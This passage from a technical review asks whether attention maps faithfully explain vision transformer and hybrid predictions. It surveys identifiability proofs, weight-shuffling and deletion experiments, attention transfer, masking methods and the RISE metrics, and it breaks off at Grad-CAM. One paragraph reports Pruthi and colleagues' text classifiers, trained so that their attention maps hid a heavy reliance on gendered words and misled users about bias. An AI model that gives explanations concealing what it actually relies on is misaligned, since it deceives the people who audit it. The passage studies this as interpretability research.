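According to the survey by Bibal and colleagues, Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that faithfulness comes in degrees and that researchers should measure whether a method is faithful enough to be accepted as an explanation. This seems right for images. A map that gets only the rough ranking of regions right could show that a boat classifier relies on water, but it would be useless for deciding which of two adjacent spots on a scan led to a diagnosis.

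Jacovi and Goldberg also trace the dispute to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace compare different explanations of the same decision on a single input, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter compare whole trained models, so a hybrid network could pass one test and fail the other.

Bibal and colleagues report a more radical objection from Grimsley and colleagues, who hold that attention weights alone can't be a causal explanation because nobody can isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the model. Hybrids make this even harder, since convolutions and scans carry information around the attention blocks. But the map could still be useful for predicting which regions influence the output, even if the weights don't cause that influence. An experimenter can test this by covering a region, measuring the total effect on the output and checking whether the map predicted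 it.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone would use attention to explain predictions. The studies that opened the debate imply that the user is a model developer who wants to know which inputs mattered most. Input saliency methods, which score each part of the input directly, were built to answer that question. Bibal and colleagues reply that the network learns attention weights anyway, so it would be convenient if they could also serve as explanations, and that the debate has led to methods that improve them.

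Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention maps in a hybrid network. A gradient from the class score back to the pixels passes through every convolution, scan and attention block, while an attention map covers only the attention blocks. Saliency methods can also mislead, and the survey cites several cases. Nor do they show where a particular block got its information, which a researcher would want to know when studying what scans and attention each contribute. An attribution method is the better default for ranking image regions by influence, while attention maps are more useful for studying the attention blocks.

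### Reasons that people can use

An attention map can rank regions correctly and still not help the person looking at it. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) assumed that attention weights correlate well with feature importance on some tasks, then tested whether attention-based explanations increased people's trust in the model and reliance on it. They concluded that attention can't be used as an explanation even on those tasks. More trust isn't always desirable, since a good explanation of a bad model should reduce it. A better test would be whether people rely on the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

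An attention map can also be convincing but misleading. Pruthi and colleagues, as summarised by Bibal and colleagues, trained text classifiers with a penalty that kept attention on gendered words low, even though the models still relied heavily on them. The words disappeared from the maps, and users wrongly believed the models were unbiased.

Bibal and colleagues see promise in supervised attention, which trains a network to attend where people say it should. Several of the studies they review report both better accuracy and explanations that users accept more readily. But once a network has learned to match human maps, a match no longer shows that it reasons as people do. A hybrid could match the maps in its attention blocks while its scans carry other evidence to the classifier.

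### When different weights give the same output

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) give a mathematical counterpart to Jain and Wallace's demand for uniqueness. They call attention weights identifiable if a head's output determines them uniquely. For each query, that output is a weighted sum of value vectors. When there are more tokens than entries in a value vector, some of the vectors are combinations of others, and different weights can produce the same sum.

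Different attention maps can produce the same output. For example, if three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) and (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) both give an output of 2. The first map highlights the middle token, and the second highlights the two outer tokens.

In general, with $N$ tokens and value vectors of width $d_v$, the weights of one query can change in at least

$$N-d_v-1$$

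independent directions without changing the output, provided this number is positive. The −1 comes from the rule that the weights must sum to 1. They must also stay positive, but softmax weights are always above zero, so small enough changes are always possible. The proof concerns one head at a time and doesn't depend on the layers around it, so it carries over to the attention blocks of a hybrid in full.

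| Attention block | Tokens | Width of value vectors | Free directions (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, Base | 197 | 64 | 132 |
| MambaVision-T, stage three | 196 | 40 | 155 |
| MambaVision-T, stage four | 49 | 40 | 8 |

The weights in stage four are therefore much closer to unique than those in stage three. The output of a state-space scan determines its implicit weights even less, because each channel's weights multiply single numbers. The last token in a 14×14 grid has 196 implicit weights per channel but only one output number, which leaves 195 free directions.

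Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that Brunner and colleagues prove that alternative weights exist, but not that a head could compute them. A head computes its weights from the products of queries and keys, so if these vectors have width $d_k$, the score matrix before the softmax has rank at most $d_k$. In stage three of MambaVision-T, the 196×196 score matrix therefore has rank at most 40, and a head may be unable to produce many of the alternative sets of weights. This argument puts Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to overwritten weights in mathematical form.

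The correction makes attention weights appear more identifiable, but Bhardwaj and colleagues still think they are prone to having alternatives. They propose either narrowing the keys, or making the value vectors as wide as the tokens and adding the heads' outputs instead of concatenating them. On ten text-classification datasets, the changes did not reduce performance. Either change would require retraining a hybrid and would leave its convolutions and scans unaffected.

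Non-uniqueness is compatible with the claim that a map shows where the head read from, because the network computed one particular set of weights for the image. But it does show that the output alone can't justify a ranking of regions. Two sets of weights that produce the same output can still imply different amounts of influence for a token. If the middle token's value in the example rose from 2 to 5 and the weights stayed the same, the first set would give 4.7 and the second 2.3. The weights therefore contain information about how the output would respond to a change, even when we can't tell from the present output which weights produced it.

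Brunner and colleagues propose effective attention, which removes the part of each row of weights that has no effect on the output. Both rows in the example become (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). The result is unique because it depends only on the head's output and the values. For the same reason, it is a poor record of which tokens the head attended to. Its largest entry is for the third token, which had only 5% of the weight in the first row.

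In the language model BERT, whose heads have a width of 64, effective and ordinary attention were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and became less similar as texts grew longer. Ordinary attention peaked on separator tokens in the middle layers, but effective attention did not. Effective attention can also be computed for MambaVision's attention blocks, but it removes only the part of attention that doesn't affect a head's output. The rest may still have no effect on the prediction, because later blocks can discard it.

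### Weights, gradients and deletion in one layer

A small calculation shows why attention and other measures of importance can disagree even without any mixing before or after the attention step. Take one attention layer over separately encoded patches, followed by a linear classifier. Let $a_j$ be the attention weight of patch $j$, and let $c_j$ be the class score that the classifier would give its value vector alone. The score for the image is $s=\sum_j a_jc_j$. If an experimenter deletes patch $j$, the softmax shares out its weight among the other patches in proportion to their own weights, and the score drops by

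$$s-s_{-j}=\frac{a_j(c_j-s)}{1-a_j}.$$

In the following example, the score is 1.2.

| Patch | Attention weight | Evidence for the class | Weight × evidence | Drop in score after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird's body | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Bird's head | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| Branch | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.55 |

The body has the largest weight, but deleting it raises the score from 1.2 to 1.4, because its evidence favours the class less strongly than the average of the other patches, though it does favour it. A deletion test would rank the head first. So would multiplying each patch's weight by its evidence, which is the same as multiplying the weight by the gradient of the score with respect to that weight.

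If all the patches carried equal evidence, deleting any one of them would change nothing, however uneven the attention weights were. Attention weights and deletion measure different things here. A low correlation between them shows that the weights alone can't support a claim about influence, but it doesn't show that either measure is faulty.

Gradients can also agree with attention regardless of the evidence in the patches. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients. If we do the same in this one-layer network, the gradient with respect to a value vector is the classifier's weight vector multiplied by $a_j$, so its length ranks the patches exactly as attention does. This probably helps explain why they found closer agreement with simple encoders.

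The deletion formula doesn't hold for a hybrid. It assumes that deleting one patch leaves the evidence in the others unchanged, but painting out a patch before MambaVision's convolutions changes the neighbouring tokens, and the scans pass the change on to tokens further along. Every $a_j$ and $c_j$ may therefore change. A Vision Transformer has the same problem after its first attention block, though its attention matrices at least record every route by which the change spreads between tokens.

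### Attention flow and Shapley values

Deleting patches one at a time can make important patches appear unimportant. If two patches each show enough of a bird for the full class score of 1, deleting either one leaves the score unchanged. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, avoid this problem. A player's Shapley value is the average rise in the payoff when that player joins, taken over every possible order of adding the players. With the two patches as players and the class score as the payoff, the first patch added raises the score by 1 and the second by 0, so each gets 0.5. Shapley values always sum to the total payoff, and a player that never changes the payoff gets zero.

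Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, ask whether attention-based scores have these guarantees. They argue that raw attention weights and rollout can't be Shapley values unless all tokens receive equal attention. Attention flow scores, which are computed by treating attention weights as pipe capacities, can be Shapley values if all the players come from one layer and the payoff is the total flow. To prove this, they assume that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged.

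*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. Two tokens each have a connection of capacity 0.5 to a third, whose only onward connection also has capacity 0.5. Either token alone can send 0.5, but together they can send only 0.5. Their Shapley values are 0.25 each, whereas a single run of the flow algorithm could assign 0.5 to one token and nothing to the other.

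To repair the proof, Metzger and colleagues compute each token's flow separately and define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. In the example, this gives the pair a payoff of 1, twice what the pipes can carry. They rightly call the resulting link to Shapley values trivial, because any list of scores is a list of Shapley values if each group's payoff is defined as the sum of its members' scores. Under such a definition, the class token's raw attention weights are Shapley values too. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky exclude them by assuming that the remaining tokens take over a missing token's weight.

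The Shapley result therefore gives little reason to trust attention flow as an explanation. Its payoff, total flow, is also the wrong one for explaining a classification. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that total flow doesn't reflect whether a prediction is correct, but say that it reflects the model's confidence. That claim is doubtful too, because flow, like rollout, ignores the value vectors and the class score.

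In a hybrid, the result could apply at most to the attention blocks of a single stage, where the attention graph is complete. Its players would be the tokens entering those blocks rather than image patches. The guarantee about players with no effect would then lose most of its value, because the convolutions would already have copied content from the pixels beneath one token into neighbouring tokens. Those pixels could influence the prediction through the neighbours even if the token itself had zero flow in the attention graph.

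### Building attention into other explanation methods

Other researchers use attention as one part of an explanation and no longer ask whether it is an explanation by itself. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) propose two such methods in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*. They argue that an explanation should use the mechanisms known to be central to a model's architecture. By that standard, an explanation of MambaVision should also use its scans and convolutions.

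Their first method computes Shapley values from attention. Like Chefer and colleagues' GenAtt, it multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and drops negative products, but it then averages the results over all layers and heads. One version defines the payoff of a group of tokens as the sum of the group's entries in the class token's row of the averaged matrix. Another version sums the entries that link members of the group to each other.

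Eggen and colleagues tested the method on BERT models that classify film reviews and news articles. The scores below measure how far the model's output for the class fell after the researchers removed the top-ranked words, so a higher score is better. SHAP, the standard method in the comparison, estimates Shapley values by masking words and running the model many times.

| Ranking of the words | SST-2 (review sentences) | IMDb (full reviews) | AG News |
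|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Class token's weights | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Class token's weights with gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| Links between words with gradients | 0.166 | 0.125 | 0.102 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

The version that uses the class token's row and gradients was close to SHAP or better on two datasets, and it needs only one forward and one backward pass. In a companion test that kept only the top-ranked words, SHAP did better on IMDb and AG News. The improvement over plain attention came from the gradients. The Shapley calculation contributed little because, as Eggen and colleagues point out, a payoff that adds up a row's entries returns those same entries, apart from scale.

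The method assumes that attention is the main route by which relevant information reaches the output, as Eggen and colleagues state explicitly. This assumption is unsafe for MambaVision-T, where half of the 12 mixers in the last two stages are state-space scans. The missing class token and the differently sized matrices cause the same problems as they do for rollout. One could compute a separate score for each stage, but nobody seems to have tested how well such scores would predict the effect of removing image regions.

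The second method explains predictions through concepts such as "striped". A linear classifier learns to separate the tokens of images that show the concept from the tokens of other images, which gives a direction in the space of token vectors. The gradient of the class score along this direction shows whether more of the concept would raise the score. Eggen and colleagues compute this gradient for each token and multiply it by the class token's attention weight for that token.

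They tested this on a Vision Transformer with classes such as zebra and dalmatian. In most cases, the concept that seemed closest in meaning to the class had the highest score in the deeper layers. The heatmaps were less consistent. In one picture of a dalmatian, the spotted regions raised the class score, while in another, some spotted regions lowered it at the same layer. There is no ground truth for how much a network relies on a concept, so it isn't clear whether the attention weights made the scores more accurate.

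Eggen and colleagues observed that sensitivity to a concept varied less between tokens in deeper layers, and they suspect that attention spreads the concept across the image. If so, a heatmap for a concept such as stripes does not reliably show where the stripes are, and it is even less reliable in a hybrid, where tokens start to mix before the first attention block. The gradient part of the method would still work in a hybrid, but weighting it by attention would undervalue tokens that affect the prediction mainly through the scans.

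A different approach trains the network to produce its own explanation. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of transformer reliability, describes IA-ViT, which adds a second classifier, the interpreter, to a Vision Transformer. The interpreter takes only the patch tokens as input and has a single attention head. It is trained to match the main classifier's predictions and attention. Because it doesn't need the class token, a similar interpreter could be attached to a hybrid and trained on the final tokens. But its map would show how the interpreter weighted those tokens, and the main classifier could reach the same label by relying on different parts of the image.

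## Experiments that alter the attention weights

Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights can produce the same output, but only an experiment can show how much a trained network's prediction depends on the weights it computed. The experimenter changes the weights, leaves the rest of the network alone and compares the predictions before and after. The first such experiments used text classifiers with a single layer of attention. In later studies of vision models, researchers moved attention patterns from one network to another or used attention to block parts of the image.

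### Shuffling and replacing the weights

Jain and Wallace worked mainly with a recurrent network that processes a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. An attention layer gives each word a weight, and a classifier receives the weighted sum of the vectors. They kept the vectors fixed, shuffled the weights among the words 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output. In their example of a negative film review, the network gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive, and shuffling changed this by a median of 0.006. Shuffling also barely changed the output for many other texts, even when one word had a very large weight.

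They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 for classification, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when no word has weight in both sets. In every dataset, they found very different weights for many texts. Sharply concentrated weights were only slightly harder to replace than evenly spread ones.

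The main exception was predicting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, which average 1,858 words. Shuffling the weights changed the network's predictions considerably, and the search found only weights similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these summaries are near-certain signs of the disease.

Altering attention weights can change a prediction more when the evidence is concentrated in one word. Suppose three words carry evidence of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 for a class, and their weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Swapping the first two weights changes the score from 1.00 to 1.07. If the evidence is 3, 0 and 0, the same swap lowers the score from 2.4 to 0.3. Recurrent networks tend towards the first case because each word's vector also contains information from other words. Bibal and colleagues cite a study by Tutek and Šnajder, who found that all words in such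 networks have roughly the same influence on the prediction.

The choice of measure also makes the weights look less important than they are. A probability of 0.010 corresponds to a score of −4.6 before the final sigmoid. Lowering that score by 1 reduces the probability to 0.0037, a change of only 0.006. A confident classifier can therefore stay within the 0.01 limit even if the new weights change its score a lot. Comparing scores before the sigmoid would be a stricter test.

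The experiments show that, in this kind of network, more than one heatmap is often compatible with the same prediction. This doesn't prove that the original weights were irrelevant, because the search set new weights by hand for each text, which Wiegreffe and Pinter object to.

### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They checked whether attention correctly ranks the inputs to the attention layer, ignoring how earlier layers had changed the words. Their networks classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. In the main design, one attention layer combines words into sentences and another combines sentences into a document. They changed only the last attention layer, setting its highest weight to zero, rescaling the others to sum to 1 and running the classifier again. They then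 did the same with a randomly chosen weight.

Removing the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one. In most of the exceptions, the two weights were almost equal. But many of the differences in effect were close to zero, even when the two weights differed by 0.4. For 84% to 90% of the test documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. Serrano and Smith think redundancy is part of the reason, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic.

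To deal with redundancy, one experiment removed attention weights one after another, from the highest-ranked down, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking the weights by size often took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking them by the gradient of the decision worked better still. In ten of the 16 networks that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the test documents. Ranking by the product of each weight and its gradient, which GenAtt also uses, often reduced the number of removals slightly further.

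These results are good evidence against using attention weights alone to rank inputs, because the test was lenient. Some of the 16 networks used convolutions to mix information from neighbouring words, so they are the most similar to hybrid vision networks in these early studies. On MambaVision, the same test would measure the influence of a token in the attention layer, but not the influence of the pixels at that token's position.

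### Checking whether the weights are arbitrary

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the classifiers needed attention. They trained the same recurrent network with fixed, equal weights on every word and compared F1 scores, which combine the rates of missed cases and false alarms. The score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a task of separating world news from business news. Shuffling the weights can't reveal much about attention on the news task, because the network barely uses it.

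They then trained eight networks that differed only in their random seed to measure how much attention varies by chance. The weights stayed similar across seeds for short sentences from film reviews, but varied widely for summaries of patients without diabetes. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those summaries are therefore less surprising. This variation is still a problem for anyone who presents one network's heatmap as the reason for a diagnosis.

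Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained networks to match the original predictions while attending to different words. They succeeded on the binary tasks, but their weights differed less from the originals than the ones Jain and Wallace had found by searching separately for each text. To test whether the weights were useful elsewhere, Wiegreffe and Pinter put them in a simpler network that processes each word separately. The table shows this network's F1 scores.

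| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler network did better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights were not arbitrary. On both review tasks, it did worse with the alternative weights than with equal weights, which suggests that the alternative weights favoured uninformative words. The recurrent network could still predict well with them because its word vectors contain information from the rest of the text. On the anaemia task, however, the alternative weights were as useful as the originals.

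This test measures whether the highlighted words are informative about the label. A network could put high weights on informative words and still base its prediction on something else, so the words' usefulness to a second network is only indirect evidence that they influenced the first.

Alternative weights may also be harder to train for other tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's procedure did not produce different weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Even so, Pruthi and colleagues' misleading classifiers in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) show that attention can misrepresent what information a model uses.

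### Why vision networks may behave differently

In most of these text classifiers, the weights that the experimenters changed feed almost directly into the prediction. In a Vision Transformer, a change in an early block alters the tokens that all later blocks use to compute their weights. An experimenter who changes one matrix must either let the later weights change too or overwrite them with the originals, which excludes any effect the change would have through those weights.

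Attention also plays a different role in a plain Vision Transformer, which has no recurrent layers and so depends on attention to carry information between tokens. Fixing all its attention weights at the same value would give every token in a block the same update, which would probably do far more damage than it did to the news classifier. A hybrid should fall somewhere in between, because its convolutions and scans also carry information between tokens. That is a prediction from the architecture, and none of the text studies tested it.

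Vashishth and colleagues, cited in the survey by Bibal and colleagues, report that when a text classifier has a single input sequence, its attention layer works much like a gate that scales each word. They add that this doesn't apply to self-attention, where every token has its own set of weights. The survey also includes a warning that results from images may not hold for text, and it seems sensible to be just as cautious about applying results from text to images.

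### Transferring attention to a new network

Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) changed attention during training instead of afterwards. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, they started with a teacher network, a large Vision Transformer that had learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images. The teacher supplied attention patterns to a student network of the same design, whose parameters started from random values.

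The experiments used two methods to transfer attention from a teacher network to a student. In attention copy, the teacher processes each image alongside the student, and the student uses the teacher's attention matrices in place of its own. The student has to learn everything else, including the value vectors and the MLPs. In attention distillation, the student computes its own matrices, and a penalty during training pushes them towards the teacher's. The teacher is no longer necessary once training ends.

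| Training method | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| From scratch, without a teacher | 83.0 |
| Attention copy | 85.1 |
| Attention distillation | 85.7 |
| Fine-tuning all the teacher's parameters | 85.7 |
| Attention copy from an untrained teacher | 72.7 |
| Attention distillation from an untrained teacher | 76.3 |

Attention copy recovered 2.1 of the 2.7 percentage points between training from scratch and fine-tuning, and distillation recovered all 2.7. In the control, an untrained teacher's attention patterns made the student much worse than having no teacher, so the benefit came from what the trained teacher had learned about moving information between patches.

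Li and colleagues also transferred only part of the attention. Copying more blocks always helped, but most of the benefit came from the last 15 of the 24, so the later blocks seem to contain the patterns that are hardest to learn from scratch. Copying 12 of the 16 heads in each block worked almost as well as copying them all.

A layer-by-layer comparison found that the distilled student's internal features were no more similar to the fine-tuned network's than those of a network trained from scratch. Averaging the predictions of the student and the fine-tuned network raised accuracy to 86.3%, so the two made partly different mistakes even though their attention came from the same teacher.

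Transfer worked less well when the teacher had learned from different images. With a teacher trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, attention copy reached 83.1% on ImageNet, barely better than training from scratch. Fine-tuning reached 85.2%. Distillation matched fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but on ImageNet-A, a set of deliberately difficult photographs, it scored 54.3% to fine-tuning's 56.5%.

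These experiments are strong evidence that attention matters to a Vision Transformer, but weak evidence that a heatmap explains one of its predictions, because the teacher in the main experiment had never learned to classify anything. Two students could copy its attention, with one trained to name the animal in a photograph and the other to judge whether the photograph was taken indoors. They would have the same heatmaps for every image but give different answers for different reasons.

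The experiment also works at a different scale from a typical heatmap, which shows 196 attention values. Li and colleagues estimate that the teacher supplies about 10 million per image. The experiment measures their combined contribution to accuracy across a whole test set, so it doesn't identify which patches mattered for one photograph.

### When the transfer fails

In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 20 teachers from 11 families, training each student for 20 epochs. Teachers from seven families produced better students than training from scratch did. Teachers from the other four, DINOv2, DINOv2 with registers, CLIP and BEiTv2, produced worse ones, by up to 5.1 percentage points. For the small DINOv2 teacher, neither training for 100 epochs nor using other datasets reversed the result.

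For attention copy, they copied and froze the parameters that compute attention, whereas Li and colleagues copied the attention matrices themselves. But both groups used the same kind of distillation, and it failed for the same four families.

The cause appears to be a mismatch between the networks. Teachers in the four families have components that the standard student lacks, such as learned factors that scale each block's update, an extra normalisation step or a position bias inside the softmax. When Qin and colleagues gave the student these components with random starting values, attention transfer improved accuracy in all four families. Without a teacher, the components did not help. A small student with the DINOv2 components reached 60.1% accuracy, compared with 63.1% for the standard student.

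Qin and colleagues also scored how well each teacher's last-layer maps located the main object. DeiT, whose attention transferred well, scored 51.6%, while DINOv2 scored 69.8% even though its attention failed to transfer well. For BEiTv2, adding the missing components lowered the student's localisation score from 68.2% to 51.6% but turned the loss in accuracy into a gain. Maps that locate the object better are therefore not necessarily more useful to a network.

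All the teachers and students were transformers without state-space layers. If a missing scaling factor can make attention patterns harmful, patterns from MambaVision would probably be even less useful without the convolutions and scans that came before them. A student with those components could also learn to move information through them, so good accuracy would be harder to attribute to the transferred attention.

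### Blocking the regions outside the map

Most attention maps don't show whether dark regions influenced the prediction. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) built a classifier in which dark regions can't directly influence the prediction. They call the method inherently faithful attention maps, or iFAM.

The first stage processes the whole image and assigns each token either to the background or to one of a chosen number of object parts, such as a bird's head or wing. It learns the parts from class labels and general assumptions about what parts look like, without hand-drawn outlines. The method then merges the parts into a single mask that gives each token a value of 1 (keep) or 0 (remove).

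The second stage is a separate Vision Transformer that makes the prediction. It adds a matrix $M$ to the attention scores before the softmax:

$$M_{ij}=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if token } i \text{ or token } j \text{ is removed}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Softmax turns a score of $-\infty$ into a weight of exactly zero. If a query has scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the mask removes the first key, the weights change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0, 0.73 and 0.27. Because the mask applies in every block, content from a removed patch cannot reach the classifier within this stage.

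A choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so the second stage would normally be unable to improve the selection. Aniraj and colleagues therefore use the hard mask to make predictions and a soft version of it to compute gradients, which lets the two stages learn together.

The method was tested on images with misleading backgrounds. CUB is a dataset of 200 bird species, and Waterbird200 shows the same birds on deliberately unsuitable backgrounds. In MetaShift, most dogs in the training photographs are outdoors and most cats are indoors, but all test photographs were taken indoors. The MetaShift column gives accuracy for the animal that was harder to classify.

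| Version, with up to four parts | CUB (%) | Waterbird200 (%) | MetaShift, harder group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.1 | 86.1 | 88.6 |
| Soft masks | 90.6 | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| One region, without the assumptions about parts | 90.3 | 80.2 | 79.1 |
| First stage only | 89.1 | 76.0 | 75.5 |

Adding the second stage raised accuracy by about 10 points on Waterbird200 and 13 on MetaShift. The first stage also uses an attention mask, but applies it to late features that already contain background information. Hard masks gave only slightly higher accuracy than soft ones. Their main advantage is that they are guaranteed to block the background completely, while a soft mask always lets a little of it through.

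Users can also remove parts that the masks show to be misleading. In a test on MetaShift with eight parts, one part consistently covered indoor objects instead of animals. Removing it before the second stage raised accuracy for the harder group from 78.8% to 81.7%. This is better evidence than a plausible heatmap because removing the misleading cue identified from the map had the expected effect.

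Results on chest X-rays were more modest. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, but many patients with the condition already had a chest tube, which a classifier can learn to recognise instead. Guessing gives an area under the ROC curve of 50%. For the hardest group of patients, the first-stage method scored 48.1% and iFAM scored 65.9%. Removing one part and the least certain tokens raised the score to 69.0% but lowered the average over all patients from 92.1% to 91.1%.

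The guarantee covers only the second stage. The first stage still processes the whole image, so the background can influence which tokens it keeps. In an extreme case, it could keep a dog's head in outdoor photographs and its whole body in indoor ones, and the second stage could infer the setting from the shape of the mask. Aniraj and colleagues acknowledge that selectors in earlier methods could encode the class in this way. Their assumptions about parts make this less likely but don't rule it out. The mask also doesn't rank the tokens it keeps.

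Aniraj and colleagues estimate that the extra stage raises computation for a 224-pixel image from 17.5 billion operations, in a standard network, to 22.8 billion. This assumes that the second stage skips removed tokens and processes only about 60 of 196. If it only masks them, the total would be closer to 35 billion. Without skipping tokens, the method processed 151 images per second at 224 pixels and 43 at 518 pixels on one RTX 3090 graphics card. Training on ImageNet took 34 hours on eight A100 processors.

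Adding the same matrix to MambaVision's attention blocks would not give the same guarantee, because its convolutions and scans would still carry information out of the removed regions. To keep the content of those regions from every layer, the mask would have to blank out their pixels before the first convolution. The network would also need training on such images.

### Making maps stable under noise

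A change to an image too slight for a person to notice can change a network's heatmap considerably. In *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2023), Hu and colleagues propose a way to prevent this. They add random Gaussian noise to the image, remove it with a diffusion model (a network trained to clean up noisy images) and pass the result to the Vision Transformer. They average over several noisy copies to get the final map. They call the system a Faithful ViT and report tests on three datasets with the original Vision Transformer, DeiT and Swin.

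Their definition of faithfulness has two conditions, which must hold for every image $x'$ within a chosen distance of the original image $x$. If $T_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked positions in the map and $\bar y(x)$ is the predicted distribution over classes, the conditions are

$$\frac{|T_k(x)\cap T_k(x')|}{k}\ge\beta,\qquad D(\bar y(x'),\bar y(x))\le\gamma.$$

With $k=20$ and $\beta=0.8$, for example, at least 16 of the 20 brightest cells must stay the same. The second condition limits how much the prediction can change, as measured by a divergence $D$.

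Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated the main experiments with the original Vision Transformer and DeiT, but not Swin. They attacked each image by changing its colour values by at most 8/255, in ten steps chosen to mislead the network. They compared the heatmaps with object outlines on 4,276 images. They also masked pixels in 4,000 ImageNet photographs, in the order given by the heatmaps, and measured accuracy.

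The results broadly agreed with the original study, with minor discrepancies. Denoising made both the heatmaps and the predictions more robust to attack. It also had a much larger environmental impact than the other methods, which is unsurprising because each noisy copy goes through 45 denoising steps.

The mathematical claims held up less well. Kurek and colleagues examined two theorems and could not verify either as originally stated. They found a counterexample to one, which concerned when the predicted class is certain to stay the same, and proved a corrected version. The proof of the other relied on a condition that Hu and colleagues had not defined. The experiments therefore support the method better than the claim that its explanations are provably faithful.

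Kurek and colleagues also object that the definition covers only stability. A map that always highlighted the centre of the image would meet the first condition, and if the predictions were stable too, it would count as faithful without reflecting anything the network had used. Stability still matters, because a map that changes completely when invisible noise is added to the image is a poor guide to what the network depends on.

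The procedure would be easy to apply to a hybrid, because the noise and denoising come before the network's first layer. But the resulting map would describe how MambaVision responds to denoised copies of the image, and the diffusion model may have removed fine details that affected the original prediction.

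## Experiments that remove image regions

Changing the attention weights shows how much a network depends on them, but a person looking at a heatmap usually wants to know whether the highlighted part of the image mattered. Removing that part and running the network again tests this directly. This works on any network, including hybrids, but it is hard to decide what should replace the missing region.

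### Deletion and insertion

The two standard tests come from *RISE* (2018), by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko. They wanted tests that don't need human-drawn object outlines, because a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road.

The deletion test has five steps:

1. Run the network on the whole image and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Rank the pixels by their brightness in the heatmap.
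3. Set the highest-ranked few percent to a constant value, usually zero, and record the new probability.
4. Repeat with the next few percent until no pixels are left.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction removed and measure the area under the curve.

Suppose the experimenter removes the image in four equal steps, and the probabilities are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Each step covers a quarter of the horizontal axis, so the area is

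$$\frac14\left(\frac{0.9+0.5}{2}+\frac{0.5+0.3}{2}+\frac{0.3+0.2}{2}+\frac{0.2+0.1}{2}\right)=0.375.$$

This is the deletion AUC. Another heatmap might rank the same regions differently and give probabilities of 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, for an area of 0.61. The first map is better by this test because removing its brightest regions first lowers the probability sooner.

The area also depends on how confident the network was at the start. If the probability started at 0.45 and fell in the same proportions as in the first example, the deletion AUC would be 0.19, even though the ranking would be no better. Comparisons between networks therefore need a reference, such as the score for removing pixels in random order.

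The insertion test in the *Supplementary material for "RISE"* (2018) starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first. A higher area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues chose different fills for the insertion and deletion tests. On a blank canvas, a classifier might mistake an oval patch of restored pixels for a balloon, and a blurred canvas makes such mistakes less likely. In the deletion test, blurring a small region removes too little, because a good classifier can often infer the missing detail from the surroundings.

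Both tests are still widely used, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a model to produce heatmaps that score well on them. A good score is weaker evidence that such a heatmap is accurate, because training can raise the score through quirks of the test.

### Grad-CAM and RISE

Two methods that don't use attention weights often serve as comparisons. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced the first for convolutional networks. It takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and weights each channel by how strongly the class score responds to it:

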